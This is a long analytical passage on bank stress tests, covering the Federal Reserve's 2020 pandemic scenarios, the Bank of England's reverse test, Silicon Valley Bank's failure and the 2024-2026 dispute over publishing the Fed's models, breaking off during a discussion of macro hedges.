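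| Scenario | Peak unemployment | Fall in output | Loan losses | Lowest aggregate CET1 ratio | Lowest ratio, weakest quarter of banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 10.0% | 8.5% | $430bn | 9.9% | 8.0% |
| V-shaped | 19.5% | 10.0% | $560bn | 9.5% | 7.5% |
| U-shaped | 15.6% | 13.8% | $700bn | 8.1% | 5.5% |
| W-shaped | 16.0% | 12.4% | $680bn | 7.7% | 4.8% |

Of the three new paths, the V-shaped recession had the highest unemployment but the smallest losses. A household can often get through a few months without wages, but not two years, so how long unemployment lasts matters as well as how high it peaks. Actual unemployment peaked at 14.7% but had fallen to 7.9% by September, so the peak alone exaggerates how much worse the real recession was for banks than the February scenario.

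The W-shaped path left banks with less capital than the U-shaped one, even though they lost slightly less on loans within the nine quarters. Losses were still high when the nine quarters ended, so banks had to make larger provisions for the following year.

The Federal Reserve also adjusted the data for events the scenario could not represent. It assumed every bank's corporate lending had grown by 12% in the first quarter, because companies had drawn on their credit lines. It lowered the credit ratings of borrowers in retail, travel and hospitality by one letter grade. It kept the February scenario's 50% fall in share prices, although by June the market had largely moved the other way. It left out the effects of government support for households and companies, so the projections show roughly what banks might have lost without that support.

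The Federal Reserve (2020) announced that most banks would remain well capitalized in the two worst scenarios but that "several would approach minimum capital levels". The weakest banks may have been in a worse position than this suggests. In the W-shaped scenario, about eight of the 33 ended up with capital ratios at or below 4.8%, compared with the 4.5% minimum, before any dividends or buybacks. Payouts in the first half of 2020 alone would have lowered the aggregate ratio by about half a point. If those eight banks had paid out at the average rate, they would all have fallen below the minimum.

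### Why the Federal Reserve did not name the weak banks

The Federal Reserve published each bank's result for the February scenario, but only combined results for the other three. Quarles (2020) explained in *Statement by Vice Chair for Supervision Quarles* that these three scenarios were approximations that did not follow the published policy on scenarios. Banks had not seen them in advance, and the Federal Reserve had adjusted balance sheets instead of recalculating them. He said the purpose was to understand the banking system as a whole, and that even the banks had not received their individual results.

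Critics thought this defeated the point of a stress test. *An Open Letter to Randal K. Quarles* (2020), on the economics blog Money and Banking, expressed "profound disappointment" at the plan. Another post on the blog, *Stress tests lack COVID-scale stress*, quotes a letter in which three senators called transparency about results a "bedrock principle" of the tests. It also quotes former Federal Reserve governor Jeremy Stein, who worried that the test had become "something of a compliance exercise".

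Quarles had a reasonable point about accuracy. An assumption of 12% growth in corporate lending would have made a bank whose lending had grown by 3% look weaker than it was, and such errors matter more for one bank than for the total. But supervisors had also worked quickly in 2009 and still published a figure for each bank. In June 2020 they had no offer of public capital like the Treasury's in 2009, so naming eight weak banks would have carried a greater risk of runs, a risk Quarles did not mention.

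### The limits on dividends and buybacks

The Federal Reserve still used the February scenario to set each bank's stress capital buffer. Basing the buffers on the harsher paths would have raised capital requirements during a recession. The Federal Reserve instead limited payouts to shareholders, which kept capital in the banks.

For the third quarter of 2020, the Federal Reserve barred large banks from buying back shares, apart from some purchases for employee schemes. It also barred them from raising dividends and capped each bank's quarterly dividend at its average quarterly profit over the past year. For the first time, it told every bank to submit a new capital plan. Buybacks had made up about 70% of payouts in recent years, but most of the banks had already stopped them in March, so the ban mainly kept them from resuming.

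The American Action Forum, a think tank, objected in *U.S. Banks Sufficiently Capitalized Even Against Worst-Case Coronavirus Scenarios* that the Federal Reserve's results did not support the limits on payouts, since all the banks had enough capital. That claim is hard to reconcile with the results for the weakest quarter of banks in the W-shaped scenario. The objection applies better to the strong banks, which faced the same limits. A common rule had one advantage for the weak banks, because a bank that cuts its payouts alone may alarm investors.

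The Federal Reserve extended the limits to the fourth quarter and ran a second full test, with results in December. This time it published the scenarios in advance and gave results for each bank.

| | June, severely adverse | December, severely adverse | December, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak unemployment | 10% | 12.5% | 11% |
| Total losses | $550bn | $629bn | $612bn |
| Provisions | $489bn | $429bn | $440bn |
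| CET1 ratio at the start | 12.0% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Lowest CET1 ratio | 9.9% | 9.6% | 9.7% |

Losses were higher than in June but provisions were lower, because banks had more than doubled their allowances in the first half of the year. The Federal Reserve calculated that provisions would otherwise have been about $100bn higher. All the banks stayed above their risk-based minimums.

The Federal Reserve (2020) again left capital requirements unchanged and allowed buybacks to resume in the first quarter of 2021. Dividends and buybacks together could not exceed average quarterly profit over the past year, and Banking Dive reported that dividends alone remained capped at their level in the second quarter of 2020. A bank that had earned $8bn in the year could therefore pay out $2bn in the quarter, or $0.8bn in buybacks if its dividend was $1.2bn. Soon afterwards, JPMorgan Chase said it would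 buy back $30bn of shares, starting in the first quarter. In March the Federal Reserve (2021) announced that the extra limits would end for most banks after 30 June.

### Britain asks how bad the recession would have to be

In its *Financial Stability Report* (August 2020), the Bank of England worked backwards from a loss of capital instead of choosing a new scenario. Its 2019 test had reduced the major banks' aggregate CET1 ratio by 5.2 percentage points. The Bank asked what kind of recession would cause the same fall again, starting from a ratio of 14.8%.

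The answer was about £120bn of loan losses over two years. The Bank then used past relationships between the economy and loan losses to find recessions that would cause losses that large. For example, each extra percentage point of British unemployment, averaged over six quarters, would add about £3.5bn, so unemployment 8 points higher would add roughly £28bn. The rest would have to come from lower output, lower house prices and recessions abroad. To reach £120bn, the economy would have to lose about twice as much output to the pandemic as in the Bank's central forecast, and unemployment would have to reach about 15%.

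The Bank called this a reverse stress test, though it acknowledged that the term usually means a test that starts from a bank's failure. Even after losses of £120bn, the banks would have used only about 60% of the capital they had above their minimum requirements. The Bank concluded that the banks could keep lending, and that they would make the recession worse if they cut credit to protect themselves.

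Capital relief under the IFRS 9 accounting rules accounted for some of this apparent strength, adding 1.5 points back to the ratio. Without it, the same losses would have lowered the ratio by about 6.7 points and used up roughly three-quarters of the buffers. The Bank also relied on its own estimates, without asking the banks for detailed projections.

The exercise suited a period when forecasts changed every month. A conventional test becomes less useful when its scenario is out of date, but the Bank could compare each new forecast with the recession that would cause £120bn of losses. In May it had estimated losses of about £80bn in an illustrative scenario, and by August it expected somewhat less. The banks reported credit losses of £18bn in the first half of the year, up from about £3bn a year earlier.

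The EBA (2020) postponed its own test on 12 March so that banks could concentrate on keeping their services running. Instead, it published updated data on banks' loans and other exposures, and it planned to release the results of the postponed test at the end of July 2021. Investors in European banks therefore had new data in 2020 but no EU-wide estimate of how much the recession might reduce banks' capital.

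### Why losses stayed low

The banks' capital is the least direct explanation, because capital absorbs losses but does not stop a borrower from defaulting. However, a bank with plenty of capital can keep lending to a company that would otherwise fail. The Basel Committee's *Early lessons from the Covid-19 pandemic on the Basel reforms* (2021) found that lending grew more at banks with more capital, and that the cost of insuring those banks' debt rose less. These comparisons are useful because government support was available to customers of both weak and strong banks, but better-capitalised banks may also have been better managed or had safer customers.

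Income support prevented defaults more directly. The US government sent payments to households, raised unemployment benefits and helped small businesses pay their staff. This let many people who lost their jobs keep paying their debts, so unemployment did not lead to the usual loan losses.

British lenders granted 1.9 million mortgage payment holidays. Deferrals like these give a borrower time to find work, but they only delay the default if she doesn't find it. Government guarantees on new loans moved much of the cost of defaults from banks to taxpayers, but did not necessarily prevent the defaults.

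Central banks bought large amounts of bonds, cut interest rates and lent to companies. This calmed markets in March and helped companies borrow from investors, so fewer depended on their banks. Busy markets also increased banks' trading income, whereas the tests assume large trading losses.

All this support arrived within a few weeks, and each measure made the others more effective, so no simple comparison can separate their effects. The support also shortened the recession, and unemployment would have been higher without it. Even a model that correctly linked losses to unemployment would therefore understate how much the support helped.

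For the same reason, the low losses do not show that the Federal Reserve's models were too harsh. The models estimated what would happen in a recession without the new support, and no such recession occurred. The banks' survival also does not show that they had enough capital for a recession without that support. The Basel Committee concluded that banks would have been under greater stress without the reforms it had introduced after 2008. That is very likely true, but it does not show that the reforms were sufficient. Hernández de Cos adds in *Identifying lessons from the current crisis for the prudential framework* that the shock began outside the financial system, unlike the crisis that had prompted the reforms.

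The pandemic was a better check on the scenarios. The Federal Reserve argues that a severe scenario also prepares banks for other events that cause similar losses. In April 2020, plausible forecasts implied losses up to 60% larger than in the February scenario. By the Federal Reserve's own figures, the banking system had enough capital to absorb such losses, but some banks might not have.

Banks also had trouble with their own models. Unemployment was so far outside the range of the data used to build them that many banks resorted to judgement, and some struggled to account for government support and deferred payments.

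### Whether banks were willing to use their buffers

Supervisors intend banks to run down their buffers in a recession and keep lending. In 2020 American, British and European authorities told banks they could do so, but few did. According to *Pandemic exposes design flaws in bank capital buffers*, the average CET1 ratio of 147 European banks was 14.7% in mid-2020, only 0.2 percentage points lower than at the end of 2019.

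High ratios do not prove that banks were unwilling to use their buffers, since most never had losses large enough to need them. The banks closest to their requirements provide better evidence. Berrospide, Gupta and Seay, in *The Usability of Bank Capital Buffers and Credit Supply Shocks at SMEs*, used confidential records of American loans to small and medium-sized companies to compare banks that entered the pandemic with little capital above their buffers with banks that had more. After allowing for differences in demand, they found that the first group cut loan commitments by 10% more and was 11% more likely to end its relationship with a borrower. They also found some evidence of slower local employment growth. The Basel Committee reports a similar pattern in euro area lending.

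Suppose the example bank, with a requirement of 7.9%, falls from 11% to 8% in a recession. It still has 3.5 points of capital above the 4.5% minimum, but it is only 0.1 points from entering its buffer. If it treats 7.9% as the real minimum, it will cut lending even though most of those 3.5 points are still available to absorb losses.

Researchers disagree about why banks behave this way. *Scant use of capital buffers during the pandemic* (2021) concludes from a statistical analysis that the most likely reason is stigma, because a bank fears that investors will see it as weak if its capital falls into the buffer. Jones (2021) reported that Victoria Saporta of the Bank of England also raised this possibility. The Basel Committee thought that banks might have been worried about future losses. Banks would be equally cautious under either explanation, so the lending data alone cannot easily show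 which is right. Automatic limits on payouts give a bank another reason to stay above its buffer.

Supervisors can avoid part of the problem by lowering the requirement instead of urging banks to fall below it. Several countries did this in 2020 by cutting the countercyclical buffer, which they can raise in good times and release in bad ones. The Basel Committee found some evidence that these releases increased lending, though it could not fully separate their effect from that of the other support. The Federal Reserve's stress capital buffer has no built-in release and stays in force until the Federal Reserve sets a new one.

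## Silicon Valley Bank and the risks the scenarios left out

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), whose parent group had about $212bn of assets, failed on 10 March 2023, two days after it announced a loss on a sale of bonds. Its bonds carried little risk of default, but rising interest rates had reduced their value. The Federal Reserve's stress scenarios at the time assumed low or falling rates, and the bank had never taken part in the test.

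### From a deposit boom to a run

SVB served technology and life-science start-ups and the venture capital funds that invest in them. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, part of its April 2023 review of the failure, describes how start-ups raised unusually large sums in 2021 and deposited them at the bank. The group's assets grew by 271% between the end of 2018 and the end of 2021, compared with 29% for the banking industry. SVB put much of the money into long-dated mortgage securities issued by the government or its agencies.

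| End of 2022 | SVB | Other large US banks, excluding the very largest |
|---|---|---|
| Securities as a share of assets | 55% | 25% |
| Share of securities classed as held to maturity | 78% | 42% |
| Share of deposits that were uninsured | 94% | 41% |
| CET1 ratio | 12% | 10% |

If a bank intends to hold a security until it matures, it records the security at roughly the price it paid. If the market price then falls, the bank discloses the unrealised loss in its financial statements but does not deduct it from profit or capital. The bank records securities that it may sell earlier, called available for sale, at market value.

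SVB's held-to-maturity securities had an average duration of 6.2 years, so each percentage point rise in interest rates cut their value by about 6.2%. During 2022 the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds rose by roughly 2.4 points, from about 1.5% to just under 4%. That implies a fall of about 15% on a portfolio of about $91bn, or some $14bn, which is about as much as the group's entire CET1 capital of $13.7bn.

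The bank's managers had removed hedges that would have protected it against rising rates. When its models showed in April 2022 that it was breaching its own limit on interest rate risk, they changed the assumption about how long depositors would stay.

Venture capital funding fell sharply in the second half of 2022, and start-ups withdrew cash to pay their bills. On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold $21bn of its available-for-sale securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8bn and planned to raise $2.25bn from investors. Depositors, many of whom belonged to the same network of investors and companies, took this as a sign of distress and withdrew more than $40bn the next day. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost $19bn of deposits over 16 days in 2008. SVB expected customers to withdraw over $100bn more on 10 March, which would have brought the total to about 85% of its deposits. California's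 bank supervisor closed the bank that morning.

### Why the bank had not taken the test

After the 2008 crisis, Congress required stress tests for banking groups with at least $50bn of assets. A 2018 law raised the general threshold to $250bn and let the Federal Reserve decide which rules to apply to banks between $100bn and $250bn. In 2019 the Federal Reserve put most banks of that size on a two-year testing cycle and gave them long transition periods. SVB's assets passed $100bn in June 2021, and its first supervisory test would have been in 2024. The Federal Reserve says that under the earlier rules SVB would have been tested in 2020 and every year after that.

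The 2019 rules also let more banks leave unrealised losses on available-for-sale securities out of regulatory capital. Counting those losses would have lowered SVB's CET1 ratio at the end of 2022 from 12.1% to 10.4%, which was still comfortable. But most of SVB's unrealised losses, $14bn, were on held-to-maturity securities, and neither the old rules nor the new ones counted those. Deducting them as well, with the same allowance for tax, would have left a ratio of about 1.5%.

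### Whether the 2022 or 2023 scenario would have caught it

The table compares interest rates in the scenarios with actual rates. The figures come from the Federal Reserve's *2022 Stress Test Scenarios* (2022) and *2023 Stress Test Scenarios* (2023).

| | Three-month Treasury rate | Ten-year Treasury yield |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | About 0% | About 1.5% |
| 2022 severely adverse scenario, low point | Near 0% | 0.75% |
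| 2022 baseline, early 2025 | About 1.5% | About 2.5% |
| Actual, end of 2022 | About 4% | Just under 4% |
| 2023 severely adverse scenario, low point | Near 0% | About 0.7% |

By the end of 2022, rates had risen much further than even the baseline had assumed for early 2025. The American Bankers Association (2022) had already pointed out that some financial conditions were tighter than in the severely adverse scenario, in which the 30-year mortgage rate peaked at 3.8%. It also noted that a similar rise in short-term rates in 1994 had not led to more bank failures.

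Falling rates raise the value of bonds. In the 2023 test, the unrealised losses that the largest banks had to count in their capital shrank from $98bn to $61bn during the hypothetical recession, according to the Federal Reserve. At SVB, a fall of more than three percentage points in long-term rates would have reversed most of the losses on its bonds, although mortgage securities gain less than other bonds because homeowners refinance when rates fall.

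That leaves losses on loans. SVB had about $74bn of loans and $113bn of risk-weighted assets, so its CET1 ratio would have fallen from 12.1% to 4.5% only if it had lost about $8.6bn after counting its income, or nearly 12% of its loans. In 2009 supervisors projected losses of 9.1% on the loans of the 19 largest firms, before counting any income. Start-ups are risky borrowers, and lower rates would also have reduced SVB's interest income, but it would probably still have passed either test. Starting in 2020 would have made little difference, because those scenarios also had very low rates.

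The Federal Reserve's 2022 stress test included rising Treasury yields only in its global market shock, which applied to trading desks and would not have covered SVB's bonds.

The earlier rules might have helped in other ways. SVB would have had to run its own stress tests, including scenarios based on its particular weaknesses, and subtract some of its bond losses from its capital. It would also have faced the full liquidity coverage ratio, which requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to cover 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The Federal Reserve estimates that SVB would have been about $8bn short of this requirement in December 2022 and $14bn short in February 2023. An extra $14bn would not have covered the withdrawals of 9 March, but a published shortfall might have forced the bank to change course earlier. SVB might also have limited its growth or foreign business to stay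 outside the stricter rules.

### The internal test that SVB failed

Internal liquidity stress tests, which compare the cash a bank could raise with the cash it might lose, did detect the funding problem. SVB had to run them from July 2022 and failed them repeatedly. Its managers arranged some additional borrowing capacity but did not finish the work, and they switched to less conservative assumptions. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that its supervisors accepted the description of the shortfall as "operational", although it broke a regulation and they should have demanded immediate action.

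In their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, supervisors found weaknesses in how SVB managed interest rate risk, but they did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. They spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have required the bank to fix its wider problems, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

This supports an argument, reported by the Congressional Research Service (2023), that ordinary supervision was more likely than the special rules for large banks to catch SVB's problems. But supervision and the rules are hard to separate, because the Federal Reserve's review found that the policy changes after 2018 had also made supervisors slower to act. Supervisors felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising them. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) warns that staff wrote the review in about six weeks, with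 the benefit of hindsight.

### Adding depositors to a capital test

A capital test usually assumes that a bank can keep its funding. For a bank like SVB, the result depends almost entirely on that assumption. Suppose a bank has $100bn of bonds that pay 2% a year, funded by $92bn of deposits and $8bn of capital. Interest rates then rise to 4%, and the market value of the bonds falls to $85bn.

| What depositors do | Effect on the bank |
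|---|---|
| Stay and accept 0.5% | Earns about $1.5bn a year |
| Stay but demand 4% | Loses about $1.7bn a year |
| Leave | Sells its bonds for $85bn and cannot repay the last $7bn |

In the first case the bank can wait for its bonds to mature at full value. In the second it loses $3.8bn, almost half its capital, over the nine quarters that the Federal Reserve's test covers, but survives that period. In the third it fails at once. Each depositor is safe if the others stay, but an uninsured depositor who expects them to leave should try to withdraw first. The bank's solvency therefore depends partly on what depositors believe about it, and a scenario's path for unemployment or house prices doesn't determine those beliefs.

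In 2024 the Federal Reserve published an exploratory analysis of something close to the second case. The analysis complements the main test and does not affect capital requirements. The Federal Reserve's *Purpose of an Exploratory Analysis* (2024) explains why it combined higher rates with pressure on funding. Banks usually gain when rates rise, because they replace old loans with new ones at higher rates and raise deposit rates more slowly. If rates keep rising, depositors look for better returns elsewhere and banks have to pay more to keep them.

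The exercise therefore made a large share of deposits more expensive very quickly, under two sets of economic conditions. The harsher set was a severe global recession with persistent inflation and rising interest rates. The Federal Reserve (2024) reported that the aggregate capital ratio fell by 2.7 percentage points in the severe recession and 1.1 points in a milder one. The ratio fell by 2.8 points in that year's main test, so for large banks as a whole, the severe scenario with rising rates was about as damaging as the usual one.

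The Federal Reserve published only aggregate results, which would not have exposed a bank like SVB. If SVB had been in the 2023 test and lost all its capital, the aggregate ratio would have fallen by little more than 0.1 percentage points. The exercise also left out the third case. According to the Federal Reserve's *Exploratory Analysis of Risks to the Banking System* (2024), banks had to pay more to keep their deposits as rates rose, but they did not lose access to funding. The EBA had made the same assumption in 2011, a few months before Dexia lost its funding.

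The Federal Reserve's *Assessing Bank Resilience to a Funding Shock* (2026) links each bank's funding costs to its health. Uninsured depositors start to demand higher rates when an adjusted version of the bank's CET1 ratio falls below a threshold, such as 5%. In one version, the share of uninsured deposits that becomes more expensive grows slowly at first and then faster, reaching all of them at a ratio of 2.5%. If that share grew with the square of the ratio's fall below 5%, a bank at 3.75%, halfway between the two points, would pay higher rates on a quarter of its uninsured deposits.

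This makes losses reinforce each other, because a weaker bank pays more for deposits, which weakens it further. The result is sensitive to assumptions that are hard to estimate. Total funding costs rise to about 2.5% if all uninsured deposits can become more expensive, but to just under 2% if only 60% can. In the cases described, the method has the same limit as the 2024 exercise, because depositors ask for more interest instead of leaving.

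### Responses since 2023

The Federal Reserve had begun experimenting with additional scenarios before SVB failed. Its 2023 test included the first exploratory market shock, with a milder recession and more inflation than the main scenario. The shock applied only to the largest American banks and did not affect their capital requirements, so it would not have changed anything for SVB. The 2024 exercise included a funding stress for all the tested banks and, for the largest ones, the failure of five big hedge funds.

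Regulators have been slower to change the treatment of unrealised losses. In a 2023 note on Mondaq, a law firm expected them to revise the rules for both classes of securities as they tightened requirements for large regional banks. More than two years later, the wider package of capital rules was still unfinished. PwC's *Our Take* (2025) reports that Michelle Bowman, who had succeeded Barr as the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, aimed to propose a new version around the end of 2025 and put it into effect before 2028.

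Counting losses only on available-for-sale securities would be a partial remedy. At SVB, those losses were about $2.5bn before tax, compared with roughly $14bn on securities held to maturity. The rule would also encourage banks to classify more bonds as held to maturity, where price changes would not affect their capital. Counting losses on both types would have revealed SVB's weakness, but it would make capital ratios swing with interest rates even at banks whose depositors are likely to stay.

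The Federal Reserve has also ordered another review of the failure. Its *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* names an outside firm, Starling, to lead the new review and describes the first as rushed and limited in scope. When Barr published the first review, he called the collapse "a textbook case of mismanagement" in a letter, but also criticised supervisors and the weaker rules (Federal Reserve, 2023). Bowman told Fox Business in March 2026 that the collapse was "a failure of supervision and a failure of bank management" (Schroeder, 2026).

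Senator Elizabeth Warren objected in a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). She argued that three official reviews had already explained the failure, and that Starling had links to Quarles, who led the Federal Reserve's deregulation in 2019. She also cited a report that the Federal Reserve had extended the firm's contract to October and that the firm wanted until January 2027.

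### A wrong scenario or a flawed method

Supporters of stress tests can treat SVB as a case of bad scenario choice, which supervisors can correct. The danger was visible at the time. Inflation was already above 8% at the start of the 2022 scenario, which assumed it would fall to about 1¼% by the third quarter. Federal Reserve staff had studied what rising rates would do to banks' bonds, and in mid-February 2023 they named SVB to the Board as an example of a large bank with "significant safety and soundness risks". Supervisors could easily have added a second scenario with rising rates, as the 2024 exercise showed.

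Critics can reply that supervisors tend to add a risk only after it has caused a crisis, so a fixed scenario will always miss the next crisis. The European tests left out a government default, and the American scenario of February 2020 left out anything like the pandemic. The 2026 test again assumed that interest rates would fall, except in the part covering trading desks.

But "always" is too strong, because the February 2020 scenario may still have left banks with enough capital for the pandemic. SVB was more vulnerable because rates moved in the opposite direction from the scenario. Supervisors can largely solve that problem by using one scenario in which rates rise and another in which they fall, but they can't write a scenario for a risk that nobody has thought of. Bankregblog quotes a recommendation to use several quite different scenarios each year, with the caveat that they may all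 miss the next crisis.

The scenario was also only one reason the tests missed SVB. Transition rules gave the bank until 2024 to take part, so a rising-rate test in 2022 would not have included it. Even if the bank had taken part, the test would have exposed it only by counting losses on held-to-maturity securities or assuming that depositors would demand much higher rates. Supervisors would then have had to act on the result.

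Barr has proposed setting capital buffers by regulation and using the stress test only for supervision. The Federal Reserve could then run several scenarios a year without each one raising capital requirements, and change them quickly when new risks appeared. He would keep the 2.5% minimum buffer for most banks outside the largest group, and let supervisors demand more from a bank in exceptional cases. But a poor result would no longer raise a bank's requirement automatically, so the test's effect would depend more on supervisors' willingness to act. When SVB failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks had.

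## The dispute over publishing the Federal Reserve's models and scenarios, 2024 to 2026

Until 2025 banks could see the Federal Reserve's scenarios and an outline of its models, but not the full equations used to calculate losses under a scenario. In December 2024 trade associations for the large banks sued to change that. The Federal Reserve published the models ten months later, and in September 2026 it finalized rules that require public comment every year. Barr, its vice chair for supervision until February 2025, voted against every step.

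### From the lawsuit to the final rules

Since 2019 the Federal Reserve had described the structure of each model and listed its main variables. A bank could learn that credit scores affected its projected card losses, but it could not calculate its own result.

On 23 December 2024 the Federal Reserve announced that it would propose publishing its stress test models, inviting public comment on the scenarios and making capital requirements less volatile. A group of associations, including the Bank Policy Institute, sued it that month. They argued that the Federal Reserve should publish its models and scenarios in draft for public comment, as American agencies generally must do before issuing a binding rule. Since 2020 the test results had been used directly to set each bank's stress capital buffer, so the associations could argue that the models were in effect part of such a rule.

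In April 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed averaging each bank's results over two years and, as Banking Dive reported, giving banks three more months to adjust to a new buffer. In October it published documentation for all 21 component models, including their equations, coefficients and limitations and the alternatives it had considered. It proposed publishing this documentation every year and answering substantive comments before making any material change to a model. It also proposed starting the test from banks' positions at the end of September instead of December, to leave time for comments on the scenarios. Finally, it asked whether it should write the models into its regulations. OFHEO had been required to do that, and had never re-estimated its default model.

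In February 2026 the Federal Reserve froze banks' existing capital buffers until 2027, when it would have models that incorporated public comments. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* because he wanted the 2026 test to set the buffers, so that they would reflect banks' current risks. He saw the freeze as the stagnation he had predicted. He also objected that the Board had adopted model changes that made the test milder but left out others that would have kept it realistic.

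The freeze probably did not lower requirements overall, since the aggregate capital ratio fell slightly less in the 2026 test than in 2025. But a bank that had become riskier kept its old buffer for another year.

On 30 September 2026 the Board voted 6 to 1 for the final rules, as Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reported. The Brazilian news site TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* gives the main provisions:

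- The Federal Reserve will invite comments every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models.
- From 2028 it will average the results of a bank's two most recent annual tests, if the bank took part in both years. It is waiting until then so that only models shaped by public comments count.
- Banks with large trading books will face two global market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count for each bank.

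The rules also set the models for the 2027 test. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to roughly halve the year-to-year volatility of capital requirements without materially changing their total.

### How averaging changes one bank's buffer

Suppose the example bank's capital ratio falls by 3.0 points in one year's test and 2.2 points in the next, and its planned dividends add 0.4 points each time. For the table, suppose also that the ratio falls by 3.0 points in the test the year before these two and by 2.2 points in the test the year after.

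| | Fall in capital ratio | Buffer from the latest test | Buffer from the two-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 3.0 points | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Year 2 | 2.2 points | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| Year 3 | 2.2 points | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The bank has $100bn of risk-weighted assets, so its requirement drops by $0.8bn at once without averaging, or by $0.4bn a year for two years with it. Averaging also delays increases. If the bank takes more risk and its projected fall rises from 2.2 points to 3.0, only half of the increase counts in the first year.

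A little algebra shows where a reduction of one half could come from. If fₜ is the fall in year t, the yearly change in the average is

(fₜ + fₜ₋₁)/2 − (fₜ₋₁ + fₜ₋₂)/2 = (fₜ − fₜ₋₂)/2

Without averaging, the change is fₜ − fₜ₋₁. If results vary randomly around a stable level, results two years apart typically differ by as much as results one year apart, so averaging halves the usual change. If a bank's risk has shifted permanently, averaging only delays the adjustment.

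Averaging can also lower requirements, because the buffer has a 2.5% floor. Suppose a bank's ratio falls by 3.0 points one year and 1.0 point the next, again with 0.4 points of dividends. Without averaging, its buffer would alternate between 3.4% and 2.5%, for a mean of 2.95%. If the Federal Reserve averages the falls before it applies the floor, the result is 2.0 + 0.4 = 2.4%, so the buffer is 2.5% every year. This could matter because many banks are near the floor.

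The second market shock works in the opposite direction. Suppose a trading desk would lose $3bn if interest rates rose and $1bn if they fell. If the Federal Reserve alternated between the two shocks, the desk's average loss would be $2bn. If it ran both every year, the larger loss of $3bn would always count. The result would be steadier but higher, unless the Federal Reserve made each shock milder. Adding the second shock partly fixes the weakness of a single scenario, but only for large trading books, so it would not have tested bonds like those at Silicon Valley Bank.

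### The case for publication

The associations' legal argument depends on the test results feeding into the buffer. Barr calls the reforms a policy choice made in response to the lawsuit, but he accepts that the legal justification for taking comments on the models remains as long as the results feed into the buffer.

Supporters also consider the old system unfair. At a bank with $1tn of risk-weighted assets, one percentage point of projected losses can add $10bn to its required capital, and the bank cannot easily dispute a calculation it has not seen. The Federal Reserve argues that publication will make it more accountable and increase confidence that the test is fair. This is a good argument whatever the courts decide, but it would be weaker if banks had another way to challenge their results.

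Banks' complaint about volatility has some basis, since the Federal Reserve itself attributed part of the change in results between 2024 and 2025 to its models. The Federal Reserve also argues that banks could plan better, and ultimately lend more, if they knew how much capital each line of business would require.

Publishing the models helps banks plan but does little to reduce the volatility. A bank that knows the equations can work out how a new loan would affect its result in a given scenario, but its requirement will still change when the scenario changes. Averaging smooths those changes, and the Federal Reserve could have adopted it while keeping the models secret.

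Outsiders may also find errors once they have the documentation. The trade groups, for example, warned in their letter of February 2026 that the test might count the same loss on a defaulted bond twice. The Federal Reserve hopes for comments from academics and financial analysts as well as banks. It has already drawn on comments for two new provisions, which Bowman highlighted in September, according to *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* (Campbell, 2026).

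### Barr's case against

Barr set out ten objections in October 2025. Several concern how banks and supervisors would behave once the models were public, so these are hard to check in advance.

Barr expects the models to stop changing, because supervisors would have to put each important change to them through public comment before using it, even as banks invent new products and take new risks. How much this would slow supervisors down depends on what counts as a material change. The Federal Reserve already phased in material changes over two years, so the old system was not especially quick either. Barr also doubts that the staff can publish the models and scenarios, answer the comments and run the test every year with their present resources.

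Barr's second worry is that comments will only make the tests more lenient. A bank has reason to object when a model overestimates its losses and to keep quiet when a model underestimates them. If the Federal Reserve corrects only the errors that commenters report, it will lower projected losses on average, even if every correction is accurate. Suppose the models overestimate losses by $1bn on each of ten kinds of loan and underestimate them by $1bn on each of ten others, so that the total is right. If banks get five of the overestimates corrected, the total will be $5bn too low.

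The Federal Reserve could prevent this by looking for the underestimates itself, and academics have no obvious reason to favour banks. But banks have far more money at stake than anyone else, so they will probably send the most detailed comments.

Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, argued that the drift towards leniency had begun before any comments arrived. He estimated that the new models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or $115bn. That is more than half of the 1.8-point fall projected in the 2025 test. The Federal Reserve expected changes to its income model to offset most of this increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the new income model relied on banks' own estimates of fees and other noninterest income,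 and banks would have a reason to be optimistic.

The Federal Reserve has since reopened this part of the model. It is asking for comments on a better way to project noninterest income at banks with different kinds of business, according to *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article by 鲍 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The net effect on capital is therefore still uncertain.

One of Barr's better arguments is that banks may hold less capital even if requirements stay the same. A bank that fears its requirement could rise by a percentage point might keep one point of spare capital. If it expects changes half as large, it might keep only half a point, which at the example bank would mean $0.5bn less capital. Banks see some of this spare capital as a cost of unpredictable tests. But in 2020 the banks closest to their buffers cut lending more than others, which suggests that in a recession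 banks are most willing to use the capital they hold above the requirement.

Elizabeth Warren has objected to the greater predictability itself. "Certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide," she said in July 2025. Her point applies to the scenario more than to the models. A bank cannot know what the next recession will look like, but hiding the Federal Reserve's equation for credit cards does not help it prepare for that uncertainty.

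Barr also warned that banks might neglect their own risk models and rely on the Federal Reserve's. If they all moved into assets for which those models projected low losses, one error in the models could hurt many banks at once. He thought the Federal Reserve should have asked for comments on whether to publish the models before publishing them, because it could not withdraw the details once they were public.

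### Hedges that worked in the test

Barr's main example of gaming is the macro hedges that some banks bought in the late 2010s. These hedges gave short-term protection against a deep recession, and they were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely.

Suppose the example bank pays $10m for an option that pays $1bn if share prices fall by more than half within nine months. In the Federal Reserve's 2026 scenario, share prices fall 58% by the third quarter, so the option would pay. If the test counts the payment in full, the bank's capital ratio falls by 2.0 points instead of 3.0. Its buffer then drops from 3.4% to the 2.5% floor, which cuts its capital requirement by $0.9bn.

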